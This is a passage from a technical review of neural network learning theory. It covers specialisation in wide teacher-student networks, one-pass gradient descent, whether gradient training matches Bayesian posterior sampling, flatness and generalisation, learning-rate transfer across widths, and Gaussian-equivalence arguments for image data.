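Maillard and colleagues introduced a message-passing algorithm for quadratic activations, and Barbier and colleagues extended it to other activation functions by treating the cubic and higher parts as noise. By design, the algorithm reaches the same universal error in polynomial time, but it cannot specialise however much data is available.

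Adam also stopped on a plateau. For a ReLU teacher with equal output weights, N = d/2 and P/d² = 5, the universal squared error is 0.012 and the specialised error is 0.00001. Adam stopped at twice the universal error, which is the error a single posterior draw would have in the unspecialised state. With tanh(2z), it stopped at about the universal error, probably because an unspecialised tanh student is in effect a linear model. For such a model, a single well-fitted solution can be as good as an average over the posterior.

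Extra width lowered the ReLU student's error but did not make it specialise in a practical time. With d = 200 and a 100-unit teacher, a 500-unit student trained with Adam reached an error of about 1.2 times the universal value. An average over s posterior draws would have (s + 1)/s times the universal error, so the wide student performed like an average of five draws.

Barbier and colleagues measured how long escape takes by counting the steps needed to beat the universal solution at several values of d. They fitted these times with both an exponential and a power law in d. A smaller χ² means a better fit, and each range covers three choices of the performance threshold.

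| Output weights | Adam, exponential | Adam, power law | Monte Carlo, exponential | Monte Carlo, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.6–21 | 27–61 | 1.1–2.2 | 6.4–8.0 |
| ±1 | 4.5–13 | 12–17 | 1.7–2.1 | 7.7–8.6 |
| Uniform | 1.4–5.1 | 3.8–8.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Gaussian | 0.8–3.0 | 0.6–2.3 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.4–0.6 |

For equal or ±1 output weights, an exponential fits better than a power law at every threshold. For Gaussian output weights, neither fits clearly better. Gaussian weights probably make the problem easier because the strongest units can specialise on their own, whereas units with equal output weights have to specialise together. But a continuous distribution may not be enough to make the problem easier, since uniform output weights favoured the exponential at two of the three thresholds. An exponential and a power law are hard to tell apart over a limited range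 of sizes, and Barbier and colleagues call for larger experiments.

These runs kept the output weights fixed at the teacher's values. Learning them does not change the optimal error, but Adam then needed at least ten times as many updates to specialise. All the times were measured on a fixed data set of order d² examples, so they do not apply to one-pass training on more data.

Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the universal error is the lowest any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve when specialisation is hard. Their evidence is that several quite different algorithms stop at this error, but no one has proved that a better algorithm is impossible. Foffano says in *How AI Learns* that the team next plans to study whether practical training algorithms can reach the optimum.

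With two hidden layers, equal output weights and P/d² = 4, Monte Carlo sampling started from random weights reached a state in which only the first layer had specialised, with a squared error of 0.20. It went on to full specialisation only at d = 50. As d increased, Adam stopped at the higher universal error, about 0.30. The theory includes both states, but Barbier and colleagues do not know why Adam does not reach the one with the lower error.

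## How one-pass gradient descent finds the teacher's neurons in wide networks

On a fixed data set of order d² examples, Adam and Monte Carlo sampling often stall before they find the individual hidden units of a wide teacher. One-pass gradient descent can find them, but it needs more data. We cannot use the overlap equations for narrow networks to calculate how much more data it needs when N grows in proportion to d, because the number of overlaps then grows as d².

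Zhou and colleagues follow the distribution of these overlaps instead. Their student and teacher have the same width, and both compute (1/√N) Σᵢ g(wᵢ·x/√d), with every output weight fixed at one. Inputs and teacher weights are standard normal, and the labels are noiseless. After each step, the algorithm rescales the student's weight matrix to its original overall norm.

### The error, degree by degree

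The order parameters are sums of powers of the overlaps. With every output weight equal to one, the sum R_ℓ from the Bayes-optimal theory becomes

R_ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ^ℓ,

and Q_ℓ and T_ℓ are the same sums over the student–student and teacher–teacher overlaps. If every weight vector has squared length d, the Hermite expansion of the activation function splits the generalisation error e into one term for each degree:

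2e = Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) (T_ℓ − 2R_ℓ + Q_ℓ).

The linear term vanishes when the student's weight vectors have the same sum as the teacher's. The quadratic term vanishes when the student's and teacher's weight matrices give the same product WᵀW. Only the cubic and higher terms can reveal the individual units, as is also the case for the Bayes-optimal learner.

At random initialization, all student–teacher overlaps are of order 1/√d. For ReLU units, the error is then 0.34, of which the linear term contributes 0.25, the quadratic term 0.08 and the remaining terms 0.011.

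### Two stages without individual alignment

The student learns the linear part first. On average, one step changes R₁ by (2ημ₁²/d)(T₁ − R₁) and Q₁ by (4ημ₁²/d)(R₁ − Q₁). The linear term of the error therefore decays as exp(−4ημ₁²P/d), which is exp(−ηP/d) for ReLU. The ReLU student's error falls to 0.09 after a few multiples of d/η examples.

The quadratic part takes of order d²/η examples, and its equations do not close by themselves. The change in R₂ depends on sums of products such as TᵢⱼRᵢₘRⱼₘ, which are not functions of the order parameters. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat any small set of overlaps as jointly Gaussian. In this approximation, two overlaps are correlated only if they share a unit. For example, Rᵢₘ and Rⱼₘ share student unit m, and their covariance is Tᵢⱼ/d. Every product then reduces to first and second moments, and the average changes per step are

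R₂: (4ημ₂²/d²) [T₂ − Q₂ + (d/N)R₂(Q₂ − R₂)]

Q₂: (8ημ₂²/d²) [2(R₂ − Q₂) + (d/N)(R₂ + T₂ − 2Q₂) + (d/N)Q₂(Q₂ − R₂)].

These equations reach a fixed point when R₂ = Q₂ = T₂ = 1 + N/d. Since R₂ starts at N/d, the typical overlap grows only from √(1/d) to √(1/d + 1/N), a factor of 1.4 when N = d. At that point the student has learned the teacher's whole quadratic part, but its individual units are barely aligned with the teacher's.

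The squared error then plateaus at twice the variance of the teacher's cubic and higher parts, because the student lacks those parts and adds unrelated ones of its own. For ReLU, the plateau is at e = 0.011. A tanh network has no quadratic part, so it reaches its plateau, at e = 0.027, directly after the linear stage.

In simulations with N = 400 and d = 100, the predicted error followed the measured error down to the plateau for ReLU, tanh and ELU (a smoother variant of ReLU). For an activation with only linear and quadratic terms, the predicted error followed the measured error down to zero.

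### How long specialisation takes

Let ω be the largest overlap of one student unit with any teacher unit. On the plateau, the linear and quadratic parts no longer push ω in either direction on average. The first part that does has degree r, the lowest degree above two in the activation's Hermite expansion. For tanh r is 3, and for ReLU it is 4, because ReLU has only even terms beyond the linear one. The average change in ω per step is approximately

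(2rηε²/(Nd)) ω^(r−1) − (4η²ε²a/(Nd)) ω,

with ε² = μ_r²/r! and a = ⟨g′(z)²⟩. The first term aligns the student unit with the teacher unit. The second arises because each update lengthens the weights, and the rescaling then shrinks everything, including the part already aligned.

In a narrow network, asymmetries on the plateau grow exponentially, so the plateau lasts only for a time of order log d. In a wide network, the relative growth rate is proportional to ω^(r−2), which is tiny at first, so the plateau lasts for a time that grows as a power of N. The starting value of ω is somewhat larger than a typical overlap because it is the largest of a student unit's N chance overlaps with the teacher units, which is of order √(log N/N). At N = d = 560, a typical overlap on the plateau is 0.06, and the largest of a unit's 560 overlaps is about 0.2.

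If the second term is negligible, integrating the first gives a specialisation time of order

N^(1+r/2) / [ηε² (log N)^((r−2)/2)].

This time counts steps, and therefore fresh examples; it is not divided by d. But the learning rate cannot stay fixed as N grows without limit. The shrinkage overwhelms the alignment unless η is below about rω^(r−2)/(2a), and this bound falls as N increases. With η at a fixed fraction of the bound, the time is of order

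N^r / (log N)^(r−2).

| | tanh, r = 3 | ReLU, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps at fixed η | N^2.5/√(log N) | N³/log N |
| Increase from N = 500 to 1,000 | 5.4-fold | 7.2-fold |
| Steps at the largest usable η | N³/log N | N⁴/(log N)² |
| Increase from N = 500 to 1,000 | 7.2-fold | 13-fold |

The first formula promises faster learning, but for any given η it applies only up to a certain width.

Zhou and colleagues tested the fixed-rate formula by training networks with N = d up to 560 at η = 0.1. The activations had a linear part, a quadratic part and one further part of degree 3, 4, 5 or 6. The measured onset of specialisation followed the formula in all four cases. This agreement is better than the estimate of the usable learning rate would suggest, because for the degree-four activation at N = d = 560 the estimate puts the limit at roughly 0.04, below the 0.1 they used.

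### Why learning the quadratic part first helps

They explain this by an effect they call quadratic shielding. On the plateau, the student's error on a fresh example comes only from the high-degree parts and has size ε. The gradient multiplies this error by g′, which still contains large contributions from the linear and quadratic parts. The resulting noise has variance proportional to ε², and most of it pushes the weights away from matching the teacher's sum of weight vectors or its matrix WᵀW.

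The student relearns those two quantities much faster than it specialises, so it soon undoes these pushes. The remaining noise has variance proportional to ε⁴, while the useful drift stays the same size. The usable learning rate therefore rises by a factor of order a/ε², about 75 for ReLU, and the specialisation time at that rate falls by the same factor, though the power of N does not change. For tanh, only relearning the sum of the weight vectors can reduce the noise in this way.

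Zhou and colleagues checked the mechanism by training 16 copies of a student from the same plateau weights on different inputs, with N = d = 100. Over short intervals, the copies' overlaps drifted apart at a rate proportional to ε². Over intervals longer than the relaxation time of the quadratic part, about 25,000 steps, the rate was proportional to ε⁴. The derivation makes a stronger assumption, that the weights never leave the set where the linear and quadratic parts match the teacher's. Gradient descent keeps them there only approximately.

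### From specialisation to a matched student

The Gaussian description fails when some overlaps separate from the bell-shaped bulk. In simulations with N = 200 and d = 50, this happened as the error began to fall below the plateau. How the neurons aligned depended on the activation function.

- **ReLU:** Units aligned with a teacher vector or with its negative, since even terms cannot distinguish the two. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ by a linear function, so a reversed unit is not a true copy, and with fixed output weights the student stayed in an imperfect state.
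- **tanh:** Some student units temporarily pointed in opposite directions and cancelled each other's output. All of them eventually aligned correctly.
- **ELU:** The expansion contains both odd and even terms, and units aligned with the correct sign from the beginning.

Several student units could initially align with the same teacher unit. Once each is matched to a different teacher unit, refinement begins. If all matched overlaps equal R, the part of degree ℓ changes R in proportion to R^(ℓ−1)(1 − R²), which is positive until R reaches one. Growing from one sizeable overlap to a larger one takes on the order of N²/η steps, far fewer than the plateau takes.

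No closed set of equations yet describes the specialisation transition itself. Zhou and colleagues found one for students that start with a small but definite alignment between each unit and its partner in the teacher. Their equations track five order parameters, which describe a Gaussian bulk plus a single spike of matched overlaps, and they reproduced the entire training run of an ELU network. Because the units are already matched at the start, the equations leave out how that matching arises, which determines the specialisation time.

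The time estimate also rests on two assumptions that have not been proved for wide networks. The first is that the order parameters stop fluctuating at large N, which mathematicians have proved only for networks with few hidden units. The second is that the other units do not cancel the growth of ω, which simulations support. The calculation does not cover trainable output weights, unequal widths or structured inputs.

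### Information, computation and fresh examples

For ReLU units with N = d/2, equal output weights and almost no label noise, the optimal learner's threshold is 0.22d², or about 5,000 examples at d = 150. If we take the growth equation literally for noiseless labels at η = 0.1, one-pass gradient descent needs around five million, so a lack of information in the data doesn't explain why it needs so many.

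Computation is an obstacle when the data set is that small. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied ReLU networks with noise variance 0.1, where the threshold is 5.54d² examples. Above this threshold, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached the specialised state only if it started near the teacher. With equal output weights, the search time on fixed data seemed to grow exponentially with d, whereas the time for one-pass training grows only as a power of d. More examples therefore appear to make the search tractable.

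Part of the gap may still come from using each example only once. Separate papers by Dandi and colleagues and by Arnaboldi and colleagues showed that reusing examples lets two-layer networks learn some directions that are hard for one-pass training. Both results concern teachers with few directions. For wide teachers, it is unknown whether reuse would allow specialisation with, say, d^2.5 examples, so we cannot yet tell how much of the gap comes from computation and how much from the one-pass restriction.

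### Wide networks with quadratic activations

With g(z) = z², the student learns only the matrix WᵀW, and its units do not specialise. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, gave conditions under which gradient descent recovers the teacher when the student has more units than input dimensions. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, showed that with unlimited data, gradient flow recovers the teacher if the student has at least as many units as the teacher. A smaller student with N units learns the N largest eigenvalues of the teacher's matrix, but overestimates each by the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by N + 2.

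Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow on a fixed set of order d² examples. Their equations use correlation and response functions but still contain a full d × N random matrix, which they believe no finite set of numbers can replace. Even with unlimited data, the rate of change of R₂ depends on products of three matrices, whose rates of change depend on products of four, and so on. The two equations for R₂ and Q₂ are therefore a good approximation but not exact.

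At long times and with weight decay, the matrix equations simplify to scalar ones. These show that a student somewhat narrower than d can still reach the lowest regularised loss possible at any width. Below a certain width, it ends at a higher loss. With noisy labels, the error can rise and then fall as the number of examples grows.

### Fewer teacher units and unequal output weights

Earlier theories of one-pass training state how much data is needed in terms of the information exponent, the lowest degree above zero that appears in the activation's Hermite expansion. For one teacher unit with exponent k, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, found that training uses almost all its data to find a first correlation with the teacher, except in the easiest problems. This takes on the order of d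 examples for k = 1 and, up to logarithms, d^(k−1) for larger k. The leap exponent of Abbe and colleagues extends this to teachers with several directions. Learning some directions can make others easier to find, so the leap exponent is the largest jump in degree still required at any stage.

Both tanh and ReLU have information exponent one, so a single unit is easy to learn. In a wide network, the relevant degree is r rather than one, because the lower degrees do not identify individual units. A single unit whose expansion starts at degree r takes about d^(r−1) examples. The wide network needs roughly N times as many, because each unit contributes little of the output and the student must separate it from the others.

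Teachers whose number of units M grows more slowly than d fall between these extremes. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) proved that about dM examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, for a quadratic activation and equal output weights. This number approaches d² as M approaches d, in line with the quadratic stage in wide networks. Their algorithm keeps the student's weight vectors orthonormal and adjusts their lengths at the end.

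They also let the output weight of unit j fall as j^(−b). The student then learns direction j suddenly, at a time proportional to j^b. For b above 1/2, summing over the directions not yet learned at time t gives an error proportional to t^(−(2b−1)/b), or 1/t for b = 1, until the student runs out of units. Many abrupt transitions therefore combine into a smooth power law. An ordinary one-pass simulation with d = 3,200 and M = 2,400 showed such a curve.

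In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) obtained similar sharp steps for even activations with information exponent k above two. These activations have no linear or quadratic part, so the student skips the collective stage and learns the teacher's units individually from the start. Once a student unit matches a teacher unit, that teacher unit no longer contributes to the error, and the student learns the others almost independently. The number of examples needed is d^(k−1) times a power of M. The proof requires M to be at most a small power of d, so it does not cover widths proportional to d, where the theory of specialisation still relies on approximations and simulations.

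## Where the predictions hold and fail for networks trained in practice

These theories mostly assume random teachers, Gaussian inputs and analysable training procedures. Practitioners train networks of fixed width on images or text, running stochastic gradient descent or Adam for a limited time. Changing the algorithm, the width or the data can break a prediction, so the most informative experiments change only one at a time.

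### When gradient descent would sample the posterior

The kernel-rescaling theories describe a Gibbs posterior. Stochastic gradient descent resembles sampling from such a distribution, because the gradient on a small batch is the full gradient plus a random error, similar to the noise in Langevin dynamics. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives a Gibbs distribution from this error, with a temperature proportional to η/P divided by the batch size. It assumes small batches and a noise covariance that varies slowly with the weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states a stricter condition, that the noise must also be equally strong in every direction.

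Even a single linear unit trained on labels with noise variance σ² violates that condition. If its inputs have variance λ along some direction, the restoring force and the variance of the gradient noise along that direction are both proportional to λ. One-pass gradient descent with a small learning rate η therefore leaves the weight along that direction with variance ησ²/2, which doesn't depend on λ. A Gibbs posterior for the same loss at temperature τ gives it variance τ/λ. If λ differs a hundredfold between two directions, the posterior variances also differ a hundredfold while the gradient descent variances are equal, so no temperature makes the two distributions agree. Huang and Deng add that noise concentrated along high-curvature directions tends to drive the weights out of sharp minima.

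Full-batch gradient descent has no noise, but its result may not match a posterior at zero temperature. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) warns that the result can depend on whether the noise vanishes before or after training time goes to infinity. In the linear unit, only weight decay and noise act on the weights in directions orthogonal to every training input. These weights lose their dependence on their starting values after a time of about s²/τ, where s² is the prior variance. At τ = 0.001 and s = 1 this takes 1,000 units of time, and without noise it never happens. Gradient flow from zero weights therefore ends with half the error of a Gibbs draw when P is smaller than d.

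Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably does not sample the posterior, and note that even Langevin dynamics would have to run for an unrealistically long time to do so. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, defend a weaker version of the posterior-sampling claim. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, and conclude that stochastic gradient descent settles locally into a posterior at a modified temperature, restricted to the regions it can reach.

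### A million training runs

Training and Bayesian sampling could produce different distributions of weights but the same distribution of functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped after the first pass through the data with no training errors. They recorded the labels the network gave to 100 test images, and repeated the procedure a million times from new random weights. For comparison, they drew a million sets of labels for the test images from the posterior of the corresponding infinitely wide network.

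There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, so an average labelling has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The labellings that gradient descent often produced were also the probable ones under the posterior, and the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the posterior. The agreement was similar for Adam and three other optimisers.

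The agreement is less surprising than the number 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is roughly the product of 100 per-image probabilities, and the error rate on most images is close to zero. The experiment mainly shows that the same few images have high error rates under both gradient descent and the posterior.

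The neural tangent kernel did worse, although it should describe gradient descent. Its average error, 1.69%, lay between the other two, but it made different mistakes. Labellings that made up about a third of the training runs never appeared in ten million draws from it. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the kernel's infinitesimal learning rate is the cause.

### Smaller data sets

With 10,000 examples, nearly every network in these samples labelled more than 95% of the test images correctly, so any preference of the algorithm would be hard to detect. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, studied very small training sets. They drew random weights, kept only the networks that made no training errors, and compared these with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The trained networks generalised better. The method is limited to tiny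 tasks, because random guessing would fit 32 two-class examples only once in 2³², or about four billion, attempts. In a 2026 study with larger data sets, Yang, Zhang and colleagues instead found that the most common low-loss networks often generalised as well as networks trained by carefully tuned gradient descent, or better.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined the range in between. Their convolutional networks had weights of ±1, so the number of possible networks is finite. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many of these reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and penalizes combinations it has already visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the size of each penalty gives the relative number of networks with that combination.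 The longest runs took almost four weeks.

The table gives test accuracies in per cent for their smallest network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random sampling" means the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. The gradient methods used Adam, with a procedure that rounds the weights to ±1.

| Data | P | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
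| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data accumulate, which would reconcile the earlier studies. The gap in percentage points shrank in every case between 30 and 300 examples, but grew again in four of twelve comparisons between 300 and 600. On MNIST, however, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio fell only on Fashion-MNIST, from 1.7 to 1.4.

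The noiseless linear unit behaves similarly. The gap in error between a Gibbs draw and gradient flow from zero weights is (1 − P/d)/2, which shrinks as P approaches d, while the ratio of the two errors stays at exactly two. A shrinking gap may therefore mean only that both errors are getting small, not that gradient descent has started to behave like a sampler.

Architecture also affects how well random sampling generalises. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that, for matrix factorisation, random sampling generalises better as the network gets deeper but worse as it gets wider. Pakman and colleagues, by contrast, found that random sampling did better with their wider network in five of six cases, by at most 2.4 points.

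Teacher-student experiments show more precisely where trained networks depart from the theory, because the theory describes a typical solution. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that networks trained by gradient descent matched typical minimisers when data were scarce but specialised later than the theory predicts. The delay can become very long in wider networks.

When Pérez Ortiz and colleagues started Langevin dynamics near the teacher's weights with few examples, the error sometimes fell below the Bayes-optimal value, which no method can do on average. They attribute this to the sampler's remaining dependence on its starting point. Agreement between a theory and a sampler that starts at the teacher's weights is convincing only if the sampler runs long enough to lose that dependence.

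### Do better solutions lie in flatter minima?

One popular account is that gradient descent finds flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away, and that flat minima generalise well. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) supports the second claim, reporting that local entropy, a measure of how much low-loss volume surrounds a solution, predicts generalisation well in shallow and deep networks. A standard objection is that curvature is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes the curvature without changing the function.

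In *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026) chose a model without this ambiguity. In a tree-committee machine, each hidden unit receives its own block of inputs, and the output weights are fixed. The student and teacher had the same architecture, with erf units. The researchers used the replica method to calculate the typical minimisers of a squared loss with weight decay, then used it again to calculate the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Results from gradient descent with d = 2,000 and 20 hidden units, averaged over 20 runs, agreed closely with both calculations.

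They then increased the number of examples and checked whether curvature fell along with the generalisation error. Each input has one trainable weight here, so P/d is the number of examples per weight.

| Task and regime | Mean curvature | Largest curvature | Smallest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, P < d | Falls with the error | Falls with the error | Falls with the error |
| Regression, P > d | Falls with the error | Falls with the error | Rises as the error falls |
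| Classification, few examples | Falls with the error | Falls with the error | Falls with the error |
| Classification, intermediate | Essentially unrelated | Essentially unrelated | Constant |
| Classification, many examples | Relation can reverse | Relation can reverse | Relation can reverse |

In the intermediate regime, which appears only when weight decay is weak, the minimisers form a hierarchy of clusters instead of one connected set. The smallest curvature of the full loss is then zero, so the weights can move in some directions with almost no change in the loss. With many examples, the student recovers the teacher, and flatter minima can then have higher errors. The recovery happens through a jump if weight decay is very weak.

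Part of the regression result does not depend on hidden units. For a single linear unit with P > d, the eigenvalues of the Hessian, scaled as in this study, lie between (1 − √(d/P))² and (1 + √(d/P))². Increasing P from 2d to 10d lowers the largest eigenvalue from 2.91 to 1.73 and raises the smallest from 0.09 to 0.47. With noisy labels, the error also falls over this range. The largest curvature therefore falls with the error while the smallest rises, because random inputs average out better when there are more of them.

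This also limits what we can conclude from the study about training. Practitioners compare different minima of one loss function, whereas Annesi and colleagues compared typical minima of many loss functions, each defined by a different amount of data. They acknowledge that the relation need not hold among minima of a single loss function, and propose to study different minima at a fixed P/d.

### Finite networks against their kernels

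*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, reported a large comparison of finite-width networks with their infinite-width kernels on image classification. The kernels did better than the corresponding fully connected networks but worse than the convolutional ones. The NNGP kernel often beat the neural tangent kernel. Large learning rates and weight decay, both common in practice, broke the correspondence between a network and its kernel.

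The theory of kernel rescaling could explain the difference between architectures. At a load of order one, a fully connected network mostly rescales its kernel by a single number, whereas a convolutional network can give informative parts of an image more weight. Baglioni and colleagues conclude that fully connected networks extract only a limited amount of structure from the data at such loads. The explanation is plausible but indirect, because the 2020 networks were trained by gradient descent, while tests of the theory used Langevin sampling on smaller data sets.

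Comparing networks with the fixed kernel also reveals little about those in mean-field parameterisation, whose features keep changing at infinite width. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas and colleagues trained such networks at different widths on the same stream of fresh examples. On CIFAR-5m, a set of several million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, sufficiently wide networks had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test images throughout training. Their hidden representations also agreed.

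On ImageNet and on language modelling, networks of different widths behaved similarly early in training but differed later. Vyas and colleagues separated two causes. The outputs of narrow networks vary more between random initialisations, with a variance proportional to 1/N for width N, and averaging several networks removes this variation. But an average of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. The dynamical theory of deep linear networks includes both effects, since a narrow linear network also learns more slowly on average.

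### Learning rates that transfer

The main practical use of agreement between networks of different widths is that a learning rate tuned on a small model can be reused on a large one. Bordelon and Pehlevan say this requires performance to improve steadily with size and the best learning rate to stay nearly constant. Their theory reproduces both behaviors for deep linear networks trained by gradient descent on a squared loss. It does not directly cover language models, which use nonlinear layers, the Adam optimizer and a cross-entropy loss.

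Adam changes the scaling rule because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every weight moves by about η per step however small its gradient is. A hidden unit sums the effects of N such changes, and after the first steps these effects mostly have the same sign, so its pre-activation moves by about Nη. Keeping this movement of order one requires a learning rate proportional to 1/N in the hidden layers.

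In *Tensor Programs V* (2021), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested rules of this kind on language models. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. In 2025, Dey and colleagues introduced a parameterisation called CompleteP, which extends the transfer of settings to models of different depths. They reported that it used 12% to 34% less compute than earlier methods for language models.

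Learning rates can transfer under more than one parameterisation. In 2024, Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters and found that all four parameterisations they tried could transfer learning rates, given suitable rules for each layer. Standard parameterisation with such rules did better than μP. The loss function also matters. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* finds that with cross-entropy, the outputs of a wide network can grow without bound while the hidden features stay stable and keep learning, whereas with a squared loss, growing outputs make the loss diverge. Most theories assume a squared loss, which here changes the learning rates a practitioner can use.

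### Why Gaussian theory can work on images

Formulas derived for Gaussian data sometimes predict learning curves on images, which are far from Gaussian. In kernel regression, for example, this is possible because the formula for the average error depends on the data only through the eigenvalues λₖ and the teacher's coefficients cₖ. Both are averages of products of two quantities, and one can estimate them from a large set of labelled images. Any part of the teacher that the kernel cannot represent acts as label noise.

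In 2021, Loureiro and colleagues generalised the teacher-student model in *Learning Curves of Generic Features Maps for Realistic Datasets with a Teacher-Student Model*. The student fits a linear function of fixed features of the input, which may come from random projections or from the hidden layers of a trained network. The teacher may use a different set of features. Their formula for the error depends on the covariance of each set and the covariance between the two. Its predictions matched learning curves in several tasks with realistic data, especially for ridge regression.

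The underlying idea is Gaussian equivalence. Let a hidden unit with fixed random weights have pre-activation h and activation g(h). Splitting off the constant and linear parts leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with h and, for nearly orthogonal weight vectors, almost uncorrelated between units. The theory replaces it with independent Gaussian noise:

g(h) → μ₀ + μ₁h + μ_*z, with μ_*² = ⟨g²⟩ − μ₀² − μ₁².

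For ReLU units, μ₁² is 0.25 and μ_*² is 0.09, so about a quarter of the activation's variance is replaced by noise. In the limit of large d, N and P at fixed ratios, a linear student trained on the replaced features has the same error as one trained on the original features. The replacement fails once P is of order d², because there are then enough data to learn quadratic structure that the substitute noise does not contain.

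Goldt and colleagues applied the same reasoning to structured inputs. In their hidden manifold model of 2020, a small number of latent variables passes through a random nonlinear layer to produce the input, and the teacher's labels depend on the latent variables. The inputs are not Gaussian, but a student's pre-activations are nearly Gaussian because each is a sum of many weakly dependent terms, so the overlap equations for one-pass gradient descent still apply, with additional overlaps. In later work, they replaced the random layer with image generators trained on real photographs, and the Gaussian predictions remained accurate for small two-layer students.

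### When covariances are not enough

The argument fails when the labels depend on something that covariances do not capture. Suppose the component of the input along a hidden direction is standard normal in one class and +1 or −1 with equal probability in the other. Both distributions have mean zero and variance one, so the two classes are identical in a Gaussian model, which predicts 50% accuracy for any amount of data. A network can learn to separate the classes because their fourth moments differ (3 and 1), but one-pass gradient descent needs on the order of d³ examples to find a direction from fourth-order statistics alone.

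Networks trained on real images first learn from the mean and covariance of each class, and later from higher-order statistics. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt showed this in *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity* (2023), using Gaussian copies of CIFAR-10 in which each class had the same mean and covariance as the real images. Early in training, a network trained on the copies classified real images about as well as one trained on real images. Later, the network trained on real images did better because it had started to use higher-order statistics. Gaussian theory is therefore more reliable for the beginning of training, or for students that cannot learn higher-order statistics.

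If networks needed the estimated d³ examples to learn from higher-order statistics, those statistics would be almost useless for large images, which conflicts with experience. Bardone and Goldt found in 2024 that the task becomes much easier when the variable hidden in the higher-order statistics is correlated with one that the student can find from the covariance. The student learns the direction visible in the covariance first, which helps it find the other. A theory that assumes the directions are independent can therefore overestimate the number of examples needed by a power of d.

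Hierarchical structure is another departure. In the random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024, each class corresponds to several equivalent groups of high-level features, each feature to several equivalent groups of lower-level ones, and so on down to the input. With 8 classes, 3 levels, and 8 equivalent pairs for every class or feature, each input has 8 positions, and there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A deep convolutional network needs about 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples to learn the task, because that is how many it needs to detect which low-level pairs have the same correlations with the classes and must therefore be equivalent.

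The number of examples a deep network needs grows only as a power of the input length, but for a shallow network it grows exponentially. With random teachers, nearly the opposite seems true, since each extra random layer makes the labels harder to learn. Experiments that label real images with a random teacher therefore cannot show whether the theory describes tasks whose labels come from the structure of the images.

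### Which limit resembles practice?

Theorists also disagree about which sizes should grow together. Baglioni and colleagues argue that the load P/N, the number of training examples divided by the number of hidden units per layer, may be more fundamental than the distinction between lazy and rich training. Infinite-width limits set the load to zero in either parameterisation, while real networks often have more examples than hidden units per layer. The strongest evidence for their view is that one rescaling theory predicted errors on real images for networks with up to ten hidden layers. In a four-layer network, it did so with both output scalings, although mean-field scaling made the network's predictions vary less.

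Mean-field theorists put output scaling first because it determines whether a wide network learns features at all. Their best evidence comes from Vyas and colleagues, who trained networks of different widths on the same examples and found that the networks' predictions agreed even though their loads differed severalfold. If the load controlled the outcome, the predictions should have differed too. But the agreement broke down on hard tasks late in training, when the number of examples had grown and the width had not, as one would expect if the load eventually becomes important.

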